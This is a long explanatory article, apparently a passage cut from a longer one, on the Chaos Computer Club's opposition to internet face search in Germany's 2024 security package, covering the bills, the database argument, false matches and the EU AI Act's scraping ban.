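# The Chaos Computer Club's opposition to internet face search in Germany's 2024 security package

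## The 2024 security package and its face search powers

In September 2024, Germany's governing coalition of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and the liberal FDP introduced two bills in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in response to a knife attack in Solingen on 23 August. The two bills were together known as the security package (Sicherheitspaket). Much of the package dealt with knives, expulsion and benefits for asylum seekers. A smaller part would have allowed police and asylum officials to use software to search publicly accessible pictures on the internet for a face matching a photograph. The Chaos Computer Club (CCC) opposed this internet face search, arguing that it needs a database of everyone's faces and that the European Union's AI Act forbids building one.

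The CCC, founded in 1981, is Europe's largest hacker association. It already opposed face recognition two months before Solingen, when it sent Matthias Marx as its expert to the Bundestag interior committee's hearing on data protection law on 24 June 2024. The night before the hearing, the club posted the Chaos Computer Club's *CCC calls for ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces* (2024). In *Private Daten schützen*, the club's written statement for the hearing, Marx and Neumann (2024) supported the ban with cases in which, by their account, police had used face recognition without a legal basis. Hamburg's police had processed the faces of more than 100,000 people in connection with the G20 summit, and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) had given face images of about three million people to a research institute for a survey of recognition products.

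Marx and Neumann also argued that to find one person, a system has to capture every face that passes. They had cameras in stations and airports in mind, and wanted the ban to cover later analysis of recordings as well as live recognition. They mentioned internet searches only briefly, when referring to fines against Clearview AI, an American face search company.

### From the August draft to two bills

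The plan for an internet face search predates the attack that prompted the security package. In early August 2024, Interior Minister Nancy Faeser, a Social Democrat, proposed changes to the BKA Act, the law that sets out the office's powers. Police would compare photos, or stills from violent videos, with pictures on social media to identify unknown offenders or find out where suspects were staying, according to Biometric Update's *Draft bill allowing German police to search web with facial recognition panned*, a trade press report that draws on Der Spiegel. The ministry stressed that the plan did not include live facial recognition in public places.

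Part of the motive came from the case of Daniela Klette, a former member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing militant group. Police arrested Klette in late February 2024 after searching for about thirty years. A Canadian journalist, Michael Colborne, had identified Klette in Facebook photos with PimEyes, a commercial search engine for faces. Biometric Update credits face recognition with the arrest itself, but Colborne's match does not show how the police found Klette. The detectives' union BDK used the case to argue that it could not be right for police to have to stay off the internet when looking for unknown suspects while research networks could use it.

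The Greens, who sat in the same government as Faeser, were unenthusiastic. Their deputy parliamentary leader, Konstantin von Notz, saw "profound constitutional questions" and pointed to the coalition agreement, in which the three parties had rejected biometric recording for surveillance in public spaces. He added that people do not give up their constitutional rights by posting on a social network.

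According to the CDU/CSU's *Entschließungsantrag* (2024), a draft motion by the conservative opposition, a Syrian man stabbed visitors at a town festival in Solingen, killing three and leaving four with life-threatening injuries. Citing media reports, the motion adds that the man had deliberately evaded a transfer to Bulgaria. The government presented its security package on 29 August, six days after the attack. The coalition's parliamentary groups, including the Greens, introduced the bills in September, and the Bundestag held the first reading on 12 September.

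The pace left little room for outside advice. The day before the reading, Specht-Riemenschneider (2024) expressed regret in *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* that nobody had involved her office, the federal data protection authority, although there had been an opportunity.

The coalition sorted its measures by whether the constitution required the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the 16 state governments.

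- The police powers bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2024), held the measures that needed consent. Five of the six face search provisions were in it, next to powers for automated analysis of police databases and for spot checks in weapons-free zones.
- The asylum and internal security bill held the measures that did not need consent. In a draft of 7 September, SPD, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen und FDP's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der inneren Sicherheit und des Asylsystems* (2024), the sixth provision appears among new rules on knives, expulsion and refugee status.

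Because the package was divided into separate bills, the asylum law survived even though the police powers bill failed in the Bundesrat. The asylum law took effect on 31 October 2024, according to Kalkmann's *Änderungen im Asyl- und Aufenthaltsrecht durch das »Sicherheitspaket«* (2024).

### The six provisions as introduced

Face recognition software computes a face template from each image, which is a list of numbers that is similar for two pictures of the same person, and then measures how close two templates are. The police powers bill calls this process a "biometric comparison" and defines it as a technical check of whether biometric signatures agree that produces a rating of the match. The police provisions cover voices as well as faces. "Publicly accessible" means anything on the internet that everyone can use, including social media, unless the post addresses a specific, limited circle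 of people.

| Provision | Who may search, and for whom | Purpose | Threshold | Authorisation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Police powers bill** | | | | | |
| § 10b BKA Act | BKA as central office for all German police; people whose data it may store in that role | Identify or locate | Suspicion of a serious offence on the wiretap list, or facts pointing to a coming one; other means hopeless or much harder | Court, at the request of a BKA department head | Immediately after the search, except data with a concrete lead |
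| § 39a BKA Act | BKA in its counter-terrorism role; mainly people behind a danger or likely to commit a terrorist offence | Identify or locate | Danger to the state, life, limb, freedom or important property, linked to terrorism, or signs that a person will commit a terrorist offence; other means hopeless or much harder | As § 10b | As § 10b |
| § 63b BKA Act | BKA as bodyguard of senior state figures; mainly people who threaten them or their premises | Identify or locate | Danger to a protected person or building, or signs of a coming attack; other means hopeless or much harder | As § 10b | As § 10b |
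| § 34b Federal Police Act | Federal Police (borders, railways, air traffic); mainly people behind a danger or likely to commit certain offences | Identify or locate | Danger as in § 39a but without the link to terrorism, or signs of life-threatening smuggling or an attack on air, sea or rail traffic; other means hopeless or much harder | Court, at the request of a senior Federal Police official | As § 10b |
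| § 98d Code of Criminal Procedure | All criminal prosecution authorities; accused persons and others sought in criminal proceedings | Identify or locate | Suspicion of a serious offence on the wiretap list that is also grave in the individual case; other means hopeless or much harder | Court, at the prosecutor's request | As § 10b; everything if the court does not confirm an urgent order |
| **Asylum and internal security bill** | | | | | |
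| § 15b Asylum Act | BAMF, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees; asylum seekers without a valid passport or substitute | Establish identity or nationality | Search necessary, and no milder means available | BAMF itself, no court | Once BAMF no longer needs the data for this purpose |

The five police provisions share several limits. In urgent cases, the official or prosecutor who would otherwise apply to the court could order the search alone, but the order would lapse unless a court confirmed it within three days. Police would not be allowed to compare a face with live streams or webcam pictures, because the coalition wanted to rule out real-time surveillance of places over the internet. Each order would cover only one technically successful run, so officers could not repeat a search so often that it came close to live monitoring. They would have to log the software, the time and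 the unit responsible. They could not run a search if there were signs that it would yield only insights into the core of someone's private life.

Although the bill's title refers to terrorism, both § 98d and § 10b could have been used for offences on the wiretap list, § 100a(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which sets out when police may intercept telephone calls. Kipker, a professor of IT security law, objects in the commentary *AI face recognition and co* that the list reaches far beyond capital crimes, to burglary, receiving stolen goods, sports betting fraud, forgery and bribery. § 98d would at least have required a judge to find the particular offence grave, a condition missing from § 10b. Through a change to § 33 of the BKA Act, the BKA could also have used § 10b at the request of foreign authorities.

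§ 15b is a different kind of power, requiring no suspicion, danger or judge's approval, only that the applicant has no passport and that no gentler method is available. The draft does give applicants some protections that the police provisions lack. BAMF must tell them about the search beforehand, staff must check every hit by eye, and doubts about a hit may not count against the applicant. Under the explanatory text, two people should check each hit, a safeguard taken from the AI Act. Specht-Riemenschneider noticed that this requirement was missing from the provision itself and recommended adding it. She also wanted a clear limit on what BAMF could collect, because the coalition's notion of "identity" included religion, ethnicity, marital status and languages.

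In the explanatory texts to the two bills, the coalition said that police would use face search mainly to identify and locate suspected terrorists and other suspects. In its standard example, officers compare a photo of a target person with Islamic State propaganda videos and social media, looking for clues about that person and about accomplices or people in the background. Looking for clues about other people fits poorly with the provisions, which allow a search only to identify or locate the target. Clues about accomplices would be a by-product, but police could keep them if they provided a concrete lead.

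The coalition also argued in the Deutscher Bundestag text that officers may already look at public posts under their general powers, but that automated biometric comparison needs its own legal basis. This is a fair point in the bill's favour, because the practice is easier to control when a statute requires a judge's approval and sets a threshold for its use.

The coalition argued that BAMF needed the search because establishing identities early helps both internal security and the asylum procedure. It claimed that people without a passport can be identified only through the biometric search. However, the same explanatory text mentions another method, reading applicants' phones under the existing § 15a, which may be less intrusive in some cases. Specht-Riemenschneider could not see how a search used only to establish identity in asylum proceedings would add to internal security, and she found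 no discussion of whether the measure would work.

The facts of the Solingen case, as described in the opposition's motion, also do not support the face search powers. Evading a transfer to Bulgaria would not by itself have met the threshold of any police provision, and § 15b allows BAMF to identify applicants but not to locate them.

In the asylum draft, the BKA expected to spend 38.54 million euros on developing and running the search over the first five years. BAMF might need up to the same amount again if the two offices could not develop the technology in parallel, plus the equivalent of 247.8 full-time staff. In the police powers bill, the coalition wrote that it could not yet estimate the costs. It also ruled out a time limit on the new powers and planned no evaluation of them.

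### One search under § 98d

Suppose a stairwell camera has recorded a man leaving the scene of a murder. The image of his face is sharp, but witnesses do not know him and the police's own photo collection has no match. Murder is on the wiretap list and plainly serious, so the prosecutor can argue that other means are hopeless and ask the investigating judge to order a face search.

The written order has to specify the man, the photo and the alleged crime. For searches under §§ 39a, 63b and 34b, the court has to name the person only "as far as possible". § 98d has no such allowance, so an order for an unknown man would presumably have to describe him. With the order in place, the investigator runs the still through the software, which could match it to the man's open social media profile, a team photo on a sports club's website, or a stranger's holiday video in which he walks through the background.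 The coalition acknowledged that a search may take in pictures that other people put online without the consent of those shown. Posts shared only with a closed group of friends would be off limits.

Suppose the team photo scores highest and its caption gives a name and a town. Unlike § 15b, § 98d does not require anyone to check the match by eye, though a careful investigator would. The explanatory text mentions fetching the named man's picture from the identity card register as one way to confirm the match. Once he is identified, police must delete the image material they no longer need for the proceedings. They must also inform the data protection authority that a search took place and notify the man under the rules for covert measures. The bill does not provide for notifying anyone else whose face the software compared. If the search finds nothing, the investigator cannot repeat it a month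 later on the same order.

§ 98d of the bill allows police to compare the still with faces from public pictures, but does not specify whether the software fetches those pictures from web pages when the order arrives or searches a collection that somebody has already built. The coalition wrote only that a technical application is needed to bring photos and videos together in a form that allows a comparison.

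## The club's objections and the argument about a database of faces

The Chaos Computer Club (CCC) published its objections on 30 August 2024, the morning after the government presented the security package. The coalition had not yet introduced its bills, so the club worked from the government's announcement and Faeser's earlier draft for the BKA Act. Under a headline that translates as "The federal government's biometric surveillance excess", it called the planned collection of face images from the internet an attack on everyone's privacy, without clear need or benefit. According to heise online's technology news report *Facial recognition*, FIfF, an association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility, joined in the criticism.

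The benefit of face search is easier to defend than the club allowed, because the Klette case showed that a search can find someone in hiding. But we cannot infer from one case how often police would need it.

The club also accused the government of breaking its coalition agreement. One passage of the agreement rejects biometric recognition in public spaces, and another rejects the use of biometric recording for surveillance. The first covers the search only if the internet counts as public space, as the GFF, a civil liberties organisation, argues in its comments on later drafts. The second fits better because it does not mention places. The coalition could reply that looking for one suspect is not surveillance, but that holds only if the search does not affect anyone else.

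heise online reports the club's warning about error-prone AI alongside another part of the package, the automated analysis of police data. The club and FIfF complained that police would combine "the entire zoo of police databases" and search it automatically, and that the government was ignoring AI's errors and risks and believing the hype. The same worry applies to face search, because the number of errors grows with the number of faces.

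The club objected on legal grounds that the government contradicted itself by citing the AI Act. The act forbids AI systems that build or expand face databases by untargeted scraping, and the club believed the package was meant to do exactly that. Erik Tuchtfeld, co-chair of D64, a digital policy association close to the SPD, made the more explicit technical claim in heise online's report. He said BAMF could search the internet for people only "if huge, indiscriminate facial databases are created".

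### Sabotage and an open letter

On 11 September, the day before the first reading, the club posted a joint criticism of the package by civil society groups. The groups warned that the new powers would restrict the fundamental rights of millions and erode those of asylum seekers, refugees and people affected by racism.

Matthias Marx, the club's spokesperson and its expert in the Bundestag in June, was blunter. He accused the government of letting fascists drive it and said there were no technical solutions to social problems. If the bill passed, he said, nice statements and a demonstration every three years would no longer be enough, and "we will have to lead people to sabotage and shut down surveillance measures". The news site heise online reported the remark under the headline *CCC considers instructions for sabotaging surveillance*. The headline makes the plan sound more definite than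 his words do, because Marx made the remark conditional on the bill passing and named no target or method.

The No Facial Recognition campaign, which the club supported, aimed to persuade citizens to hold coalition politicians to their own agreement. Christian Mihr of Amnesty International, another supporter, argued that the state would be able to search photos of children's birthday parties and holidays. He also argued that people might stay away from demonstrations if they expected police to analyse the pictures.

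On 23 September, the club and 20 other organisations sent members of the Bundestag an open letter, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Haltung zeigen*. Like Tuchtfeld in August, the signatories claimed that comparing the faces and voices of wanted people with the whole internet was technically possible only with huge, indiscriminate face databases, which the AI Act prohibits. They acknowledged that the act has exceptions for national security, but asked members to oppose every form of remote biometric identification in Germany.

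The signatories also described the search as a new standard tool for the BKA and the Federal Police. This was an exaggeration, since the police provisions allowed it only as a last resort and normally required a court order.

### Replies from Wüst and the police unions

Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, where Solingen lies, thought the authorities had too little access to data. He told a special session of the state parliament that they needed to know what was going on online and in messenger services. In his view, data protection safeguarded a "supposed freedom" in the digital space and too often kept the state from defending freedom in real life. He wanted security to take priority over data protection more often, including on encryption, and called for data retention within the limits of the constitution.

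Jochen Kopelke, chair of the police union GdP, was disappointed for a similar reason. "We expected more powers," he said, and he especially criticized the lack of rules for storing IP addresses without a specific cause.

Neither man's reply, as heise online reported it, addressed the face database. If Wüst is right about the balance between data protection and security, that may be a reason to accept such a database, but it doesn't mean that police could search without one.

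The detectives' union BDK took a position closer to the club's on face recognition in public spaces, which it rejects in *Biometrische Abgleiche mit Bilddaten aus dem Internet sollen ermöglicht werden* (2025), an entry in the Bundestag's Lobbyregister (lobbying register). But the union welcomes software that searches social media for suspects, and wants police to use it against organised and serious crime, such as depictions of abuse. By April 2025, when the entry was made, the police powers bill had failed, so the entry is not a direct reply to the club's statements.

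The club's June objection to cameras in stations also applies to internet face search if someone must collect and process the faces of millions of people before a suspect's photo is of any use. The BDK's distinction is still natural, since the search starts with a photo of one suspect.

### How a face search works

*Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich* (Lewandowski, 2025) examines whether police need a database for biometric matching. Dirk Lewandowski is a professor at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences who studies search engines. AlgorithmWatch, which had signed the open letter, commissioned the opinion. It is an analysis on paper, without a prototype or speed measurements.

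A search engine for faces, such as PimEyes, works roughly like this:

1. A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, downloads web pages and collects the pictures on them. Pictures contain no links of their own, so the crawler has to go through the pages even if nobody wants the text.
2. Software detects the faces in each picture. A single team photo may contain fifteen.
3. The software computes a face template from each face.
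4. The operator stores the templates with the addresses of the pages they came from, and builds an index. Like the index of a book, it lets the software go to the likely places without reading everything.
5. When someone submits a photo, the software computes a template from it in the same way and compares it with the stored ones.
6. The software ranks the closest matches. The result is a list of candidates by likelihood, without a definite yes or no.
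7. A person looks at the candidates, opens the pages and reads the text around the pictures. PimEyes does not supply names, but a caption often does.

The suspect's photo is not used until the fifth step. By then, the operator may have been collecting and processing other people's faces for years.

Ordinary image search engines are no substitute for a database of faces. According to Lewandowski, Google and Bing rely on the text around a picture and simple visual features such as outlines and colours, and do not use face templates. When he uploaded a black-and-white portrait to both in July 2025, they returned other black-and-white pictures of people in similar poses, but none of the person he was looking for.

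### Searching without a database

Police could in theory search for a face without storing a database of faces. Once they had a suspect's photo, a crawler would fetch one picture from the web, compute its face templates, compare them with the suspect's, delete the picture if it did not match, and go on to the next.

Suppose, for illustration, that a machine can process 1,000 images a second and that a search has to cover 10 billion images, about as many as Google's image search already held in 2010. The search would take 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, and the machine would have to start again for the next suspect. With a stored index, the machine processes the images once, and each later search is quick because the software only compares existing templates.

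A thousand machines could finish the same search in under three hours, so computing power alone does not rule out a search without storage. But they would have to download a million images a second from other people's servers, and do so again for every suspect. Lewandowski expects that many website operators would block such a crawler as soon as they learned of it. He also estimates that a live search of the whole web would take months or even years, by which time much of the web would have changed. He gives no processing speed or number of machines, so his estimate is a judgement about scale rather than a calculation.

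Lewandowski considered three ways to make the task smaller.

- The crawler could visit only selected websites. This saves time but makes a match less likely, and the large social networks alone hold billions of pictures. Users of Instagram uploaded 95 million pictures a day in 2016. At the speed assumed above, one machine would need more than 26 hours for a single day's uploads.
- Police could fetch pictures through an interface that a platform provides for other programs. Few platforms have one, they restrict its use, and each covers only the platform's own pictures.
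- Police could send queries to Google's image search and compute templates only from the results. Searching by name is of little use when the name is what police want to find out, and searching by picture mostly returns images with similar colours and poses. Adding random search words would bring in more results, but with the same weakness.

He concludes that all of these approaches must fail in practice, and that nobody can make pictures from the web usefully searchable without a database.

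Lewandowski defines a database very broadly, however, as any systematic store of more than one record, no matter how small or short-lived. A folder of templates from one sports club's website would qualify if police kept it in searchable form for an afternoon. His opinion therefore strongly supports the claim that police need some kind of database, but it supports the claim that they need a database of practically everyone only if they search the whole web or a large part of it.

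### What the Bundestag's research service found

The Bundestag's research service examined the same question after a member of parliament asked it to review Lewandowski's opinion. It finished its report, *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), in January 2026. A new government was preparing new drafts by then, but the technical problem was the same as in 2024. The service summarised Lewandowski's analysis and asked three experts from research institutions and the private sector, whom it did not name, for their assessment. It did not consult the police or other security authorities.

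All three agreed with Lewandowski's main point that an automated comparison with freely accessible pictures from the web is not currently feasible without some form of lasting data storage. The service expected this to remain true in the near future. Their agreement is some evidence for the claim, but it is not an independent test, because the service started from Lewandowski's opinion and nobody tried to build such a system.

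The experts also discussed ways around the problem. A system might store only templates instead of pictures, or a neural network might hold the information implicitly in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. These are not databases in the classical sense, but they could serve the same purpose. Police might also use existing image search services for targeted queries, but someone else would still store and index the pictures. The experts regarded such approaches as mostly theoretical and expected long delays and patchy coverage.

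Two findings limit the club's argument. Software can reliably check, without a database, whether two pictures show the same person. The research service also pointed out that police may not need the speed and coverage that users expect of a search engine. If a case is serious and nothing else has worked, a slow and incomplete search may still be worth the effort. Clues about time, place or social contacts can also narrow the search considerably. The service called these ideas conceptual and did not think they changed its main finding.

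In the murder case from the previous section, suppose a witness recalls that the man in the stairwell wore the jacket of a local football club. An investigator could have software compare the still with the few hundred faces on the club's website, one at a time, and delete each picture immediately after comparing it. Nobody would have to collect the faces of people unconnected to the club. If police already suspect a particular man, they can compare the still with his public profile picture.

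The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), the German association of computer scientists, therefore goes too far in claiming that biometric comparison requires an existing database of all people. So does the open letter, if its claim is applied to every search the bill would have permitted. But the coalition did not limit police to such narrow searches. A few hundred pictures are not enough for its standard example, a search of social media for someone police may know very little about.

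### Bystanders and deletion

The coalition's answer to concerns about bystanders was the duty to delete data after each search. How much this protects bystanders depends on which data must be deleted.

Suppose a woman appears in the background of a stranger's holiday photo. A crawler finds the photo, and the operator of a face database stores a template of her face with the address of the page. Two years later, police search for a murder suspect. The software checks his face against the database, and hers doesn't match. Police then delete his photo, the list of candidates and everything else from the search, but her template stays in the database for later searches. She may never learn of it, and asking the stranger to take the photo down may not help because, as Lewandowski notes, a database that keeps copies can still find pictures after they have vanished from the web.

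Deletion would protect her fully only if it covered the whole collection. But then police would have to collect and process all the pictures again for the next search, which is the work a database is supposed to save. The coalition could therefore hardly promise both a fast search of the whole web and the deletion of everyone's data after each search.

In AlgorithmWatch's comments on later drafts, *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) call deletion after each search a "theoretical facade". Their main reason is that those drafts would let police send photos to outside providers, including companies abroad, and nobody could ensure in practice that the providers delete the data.

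According to Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann, the Federal Constitutional Court always treats the automated collection and evaluation of publicly accessible personal data as an interference with the right to control one's own data. That would include the search of the woman's picture, even though no officer looks at it and a computer rules out her face in a fraction of a second. An interference can be lawful if there is a good enough reason for it, but they note that the court set high requirements even for the automatic reading of number plates, which are far less sensitive than faces. They also fear that people will hold back if they cannot know who will analyse their pictures, especially pictures from demonstrations, Pride events, union rallies or church services.

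This is the best argument for the club's claim that the search is an attack on everyone's privacy. It depends more on the lasting collection of faces than on any single search, and it would be much weaker for a search confined to one football club's website.

### False matches

A larger database also produces more false matches. If a database contained one billion faces and the software wrongly reported a match once in every million comparisons, one search would return about 1,000 wrong candidates. The suspect would be among the results only if the database contained his picture and the software recognised him. Otherwise, every candidate would be wrong.

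Real error rates depend on the software, the quality of the photo and the threshold for a match, and neither Lewandowski nor the research service estimated them. A stricter threshold would shorten the list of matches, but the software would miss the right person more often. Ranking the matches helps when the photo is sharp, because the suspect's picture will then probably be near the top, but it helps less with a blurred still from a surveillance camera.

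Checking the matches by hand removes many of the errors, but it is difficult because the software has picked the faces that most resemble the suspect out of a billion, so the investigator has to tell apart people who look unusually alike. Even when the investigator reaches the right conclusion, police may have looked through strangers' pages because they resemble the suspect.

At the same assumed error rate, only about one in 2,000 searches of 500 faces on the football club's website would produce a false match.

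## Whether the EU AI Act forbids the search

In August 2024, the Chaos Computer Club accused the government of citing the AI Act while planning what the act bans. AlgorithmWatch's *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur „Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung“* (2024) supports this charge by noting that the asylum and internal security bill's requirement that a person check BAMF's hits was taken from Article 14 of the act, on the supervision of high-risk AI systems. The coalition evidently expected BAMF to use an AI system, so it also had to consider Article 5, which lists banned practices.

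The scraping ban in Article 5(1)(e) has applied since 2 February 2025. It did not yet apply when the Bundestag voted in October 2024, but the new powers would have been subject to it less than four months later. An EU regulation takes precedence over national law, so a German statute could not have authorised a banned system.

AlgorithmWatch submitted its statement on 20 September 2024 for the alliance Gesichtserkennung Stoppen! ("Stop face recognition!"). The alliance considered all six provisions contrary to EU law and saw no way to carry out the search without a banned system. *Haltung zeigen*, the open letter the club signed, is more cautious in its opening, which refers to serious open questions about conformity with EU law.

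Stephan Schindler, an IT law researcher at the University of Kassel, was less certain. In his statement to the Bundestag, *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung zu den Gesetzentwürfen* (2024), he called his assessment provisional because there were no court rulings or official guidelines yet. The European Commission published guidelines on the banned practices in February 2025, and the Bundestag's research service relied on them in its January 2026 report on the 2025 drafts. Those drafts describe the search in much the same words as the 2024 bills, so most of the report's reasoning also applies to those bills.

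The ban applies only to AI systems that create or expand a face database by untargeted scraping of facial images. It prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service for this purpose, or using it. The ban does not cover voices, although the police provisions covered them too.

### Does the search involve an AI system?

The police provisions mention only an "automated application for data processing", which need not be AI. Under the AI Act, an AI system works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that only follows rules written by people is not an AI system.

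An ordinary crawler downloads pictures according to such rules. Schindler and the research service both conclude that the ban would not apply if police built the database without AI. The service adds that older algorithms can extract facial measurements without AI. It also quotes the lawyer Rückert, who argued in Legal Tribune Online that crawlers build these databases in practice and don't need AI.

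The alliance argued instead that extracting a facial pattern from a picture always requires AI. That claim is too absolute if the service is right about the older algorithms, but it is close to true for any system police would want to use, because accurate face recognition now depends on trained neural networks. The coalition itself wrote in the police powers bill that the comparison might use an AI system.

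The crawler argument is also hard to reconcile with the service's own account of a face database. The service writes that a collection of photographs is not enough, because the data must have been processed enough to be suitable for biometric identification. A crawler alone therefore does not produce a face database, since someone still has to compute the templates. If a neural network computes them, an AI system has helped to create the database.

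The Court of Justice of the EU has not yet decided whether the ban applies only when the scraping itself uses AI. The service leans towards this narrow reading, citing the Commission's guidelines. But Clearview AI and PimEyes could then escape the ban by using ordinary crawlers, and Schindler thinks such services were probably the reason for the ban. It makes more sense to look at the system as a whole, from the crawler to the finished index.

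### Does it create a face database?

The act does not define a face database. Schindler thought that police might create one if they downloaded large amounts of data and prepared them for comparison. He did not think brief storage should count, especially if police immediately deleted everything that had not produced a hit or a concrete lead. This reading was helpful to the coalition, whose police powers bill required deletion after each search.

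Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a database is any collection of data built specifically for fast search and retrieval by a computer, and a face database may be temporary. If police indexed a million faces and deleted them a few days later, they would still have created a database.

The Commission defines a face database more narrowly than Lewandowski does, and a legal commentary cited by the research service says one must contain a minimum number of profiles. A crawler that compares one picture, deletes it and moves on to the next would probably not create such a database. Searching the whole web this way is impractical, so the service concluded that the planned powers would meet this condition of the ban.

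Specht-Riemenschneider, the federal data protection commissioner, also warned that the police powers bill might leave the BKA with a lasting copy of many files from the internet. The bill's provisions for the BKA refer to § 12 of the BKA Act, which allows the office to process data further under certain conditions. In her view, if the BKA ran one search after another, it might use those rules to keep the comparison data for a long time.

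### Is the scraping untargeted?

The most promising defence of the search is that police are looking for one particular person. Schindler considered two readings of "untargeted". The first treats scraping as untargeted if the software collects faces without anyone knowing whether they are connected to the wanted person. The second treats it as targeted if the whole operation aims from the start to find a particular person, and almost any search under the bills would meet that test.

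The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much data as possible, without focusing on particular individuals or a particular group. The research service infers that scraping limited to a predefined group is targeted and therefore allowed. But the Commission warned that people might use this distinction to get around the ban. According to the commentary the service cites, scraping can also still be untargeted if the group is very large and unspecific.

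The defence fails if the database exists before the search. The suspicion and court order required by the bill justify comparing a suspect's face with the database, but not storing everyone else's face in it. The woman in the holiday photo was in the database two years before there was a suspect the scraping could have targeted.

Police could instead wait for the order and build a new database for each case, tailored to a particular group. The service would regard that as targeted. A few hundred faces from the football club's website would easily qualify. All public profiles from a city of a million people would be less clear, and all users of a large social network are hardly a particular group.

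The service doubted that police would find this approach practical. Building a database for each case would take a lot of extra work and delay the search. It might also defeat the power's purpose of letting investigators search among far more people than they can now. The ban therefore leaves room for some of the searches that the 2024 bill would have permitted, but probably not for the standing index of the web that would make a broad search fast.

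### Who is using the system?

Public authorities have no general exemption from the ban. If the BKA developed its own system and started running it, that would count as putting the system into service. If the BKA bought a system from a company and built a database with it, that would count as using the system.

It is less clear whether the ban applies if someone else has already built the database. Schindler points out that the ban, at least by its wording, does not cover the comparison itself. An officer who searches a finished collection adds nothing to it. The alliance, by contrast, considered authorities explicitly forbidden to obtain such systems from others. This is true if police then use the system to build a database, but the act does not explicitly mention buying search results.

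### The national security exemption

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The bill's title referred to fighting terrorism, so the coalition might have tried to rely on this exemption.

The Court of Justice interprets national security narrowly, as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society against activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise the country. The research service accepts that the exemption would cover a system used only against terrorism, but not one that police also use, even temporarily, for ordinary law enforcement or public safety.

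Of the provisions in the 2024 bills, § 39a of the BKA Act comes closest to qualifying for the exemption, because it concerns the BKA's counter-terrorism role. But the BKA would have had to keep a separate system for that role. If it also used the same software under § 10b to look for a suspected receiver of stolen goods, the software would lose the exemption. § 98d and § 15b fit the exemption less well, because § 98d was open to all criminal prosecution authorities and § 15b covered asylum seekers who were not suspected of anything.

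Schindler went further than the service and described the police provisions as "normal" police and criminal procedure law despite the bill's title. The alliance also considered the exemption inapplicable. Some lawyers question whether the EU may regulate national security authorities in this way. Verfassungsblog's *KI im Einsatz für die Sicherheit* (2024) argues that it may, partly because the EU needs common minimum standards for data protection and partly because the act leaves member states some room for their own rules.

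### Buying results from PimEyes or Clearview AI

Specht-Riemenschneider told the Bundestag in September 2024 that police had no realistic way to carry out the search. She said the AI Act did not allow them to build a comprehensive face database of their own, and the general opinion was that they should not become customers of PimEyes or Clearview AI. The remaining option was to collect all the pictures on the internet again for each comparison, which she called unrealistic with current technology.

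At a Bundestag hearing on the new bills on 21 September 2026, Martina Link, vice-president of the BKA, defended the option of using a commercial provider and welcomed wording that left the choice of technology open. According to Koever's report for the news site netzpolitik.org, *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (2026), Link saw an advantage in using providers such as PimEyes because the authorities would not have to collect and store publicly accessible pictures themselves, which the AI Act forbids.

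Koever replies that the providers' own collections also violate the act, so the BKA would be using companies that break the rules, even if it did not have to break them itself. The alliance made a similar argument in 2024, writing that the state must not use unlawful services offered by others.

Link's argument supports much of what the club had claimed. If the AI Act prevents the BKA from collecting the pictures, the bill can work on a large scale only if somebody else collects them. She may still be right about the BKA's own liability, because an officer who uploads a photo to PimEyes does not build a database. But noyb, an Austrian data protection organisation, describes PimEyes in its statement *No action taken against PimEyes* as a service that continuously scans the internet and adds faces to its collection. A PimEyes customer is arguably using a system that expands a face database,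 even if they only want the search results. No EU court has settled this question.

Schindler objected to outsourcing on different grounds. He argued that prosecuting crimes and averting dangers are tasks for the state, and that the bill should expressly exclude private companies from carrying out the comparison or evaluating the data.

European regulators have already acted against Clearview AI under data protection law. AlgorithmWatch listed five fines in its statement:

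| Country | Fine |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | €30.5 million |
| France | €20 million |
| Greece | €20 million |
| Italy | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million |

The regulators imposed all five fines before the scraping ban applied, so the fines do not show how a court would interpret the ban. They do weaken the idea that police could avoid legal trouble by buying from such a company. Even if the AI Act allowed the purchase, the police would need a basis in data protection law.

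Matthias Marx, the club's spokesperson, has been involved in complaints against both companies. In January 2020, he asked Clearview AI what data it held on him and learned that it was processing his biometric data. He complained to Hamburg's data protection authority, which found the company's biometric photo database illegal in the EU, according to EDRi's *How to Reclaim Your Face From Clearview AI* (2021).

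His complaint against PimEyes, filed in July 2020, has been less successful. The Hamburg authority considered the company's conduct unlawful, but closed the case in November 2025 after sending PimEyes an information letter. It argued that the company was based in Dubai and did not answer enquiries. The authority had already told noyb in August 2022 that it could not enforce a decision. During the proceedings, PimEyes also claimed to be based in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize, and noyb complains that the authority apparently never checked.

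On 30 April 2026, noyb announced a lawsuit by Marx against the authority, supported by the club. Marx's side argues that the authority could freeze funds in Europe, order the company's service providers to delete data, or take action against its managing director. If Marx wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint, but the judgment will not by itself shut down PimEyes or decide what the AI Act forbids.

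The club's statement on the lawsuit, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026), also connects the case with the government's plans. It argues that years of official inaction have made such services seem so normal that they now serve as a model for legislation. Link's reference to PimEyes five months later makes this argument hard to dismiss. It would be odd for one public authority to pay for a service that another considers unlawful.

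### Identification rules and high-risk duties

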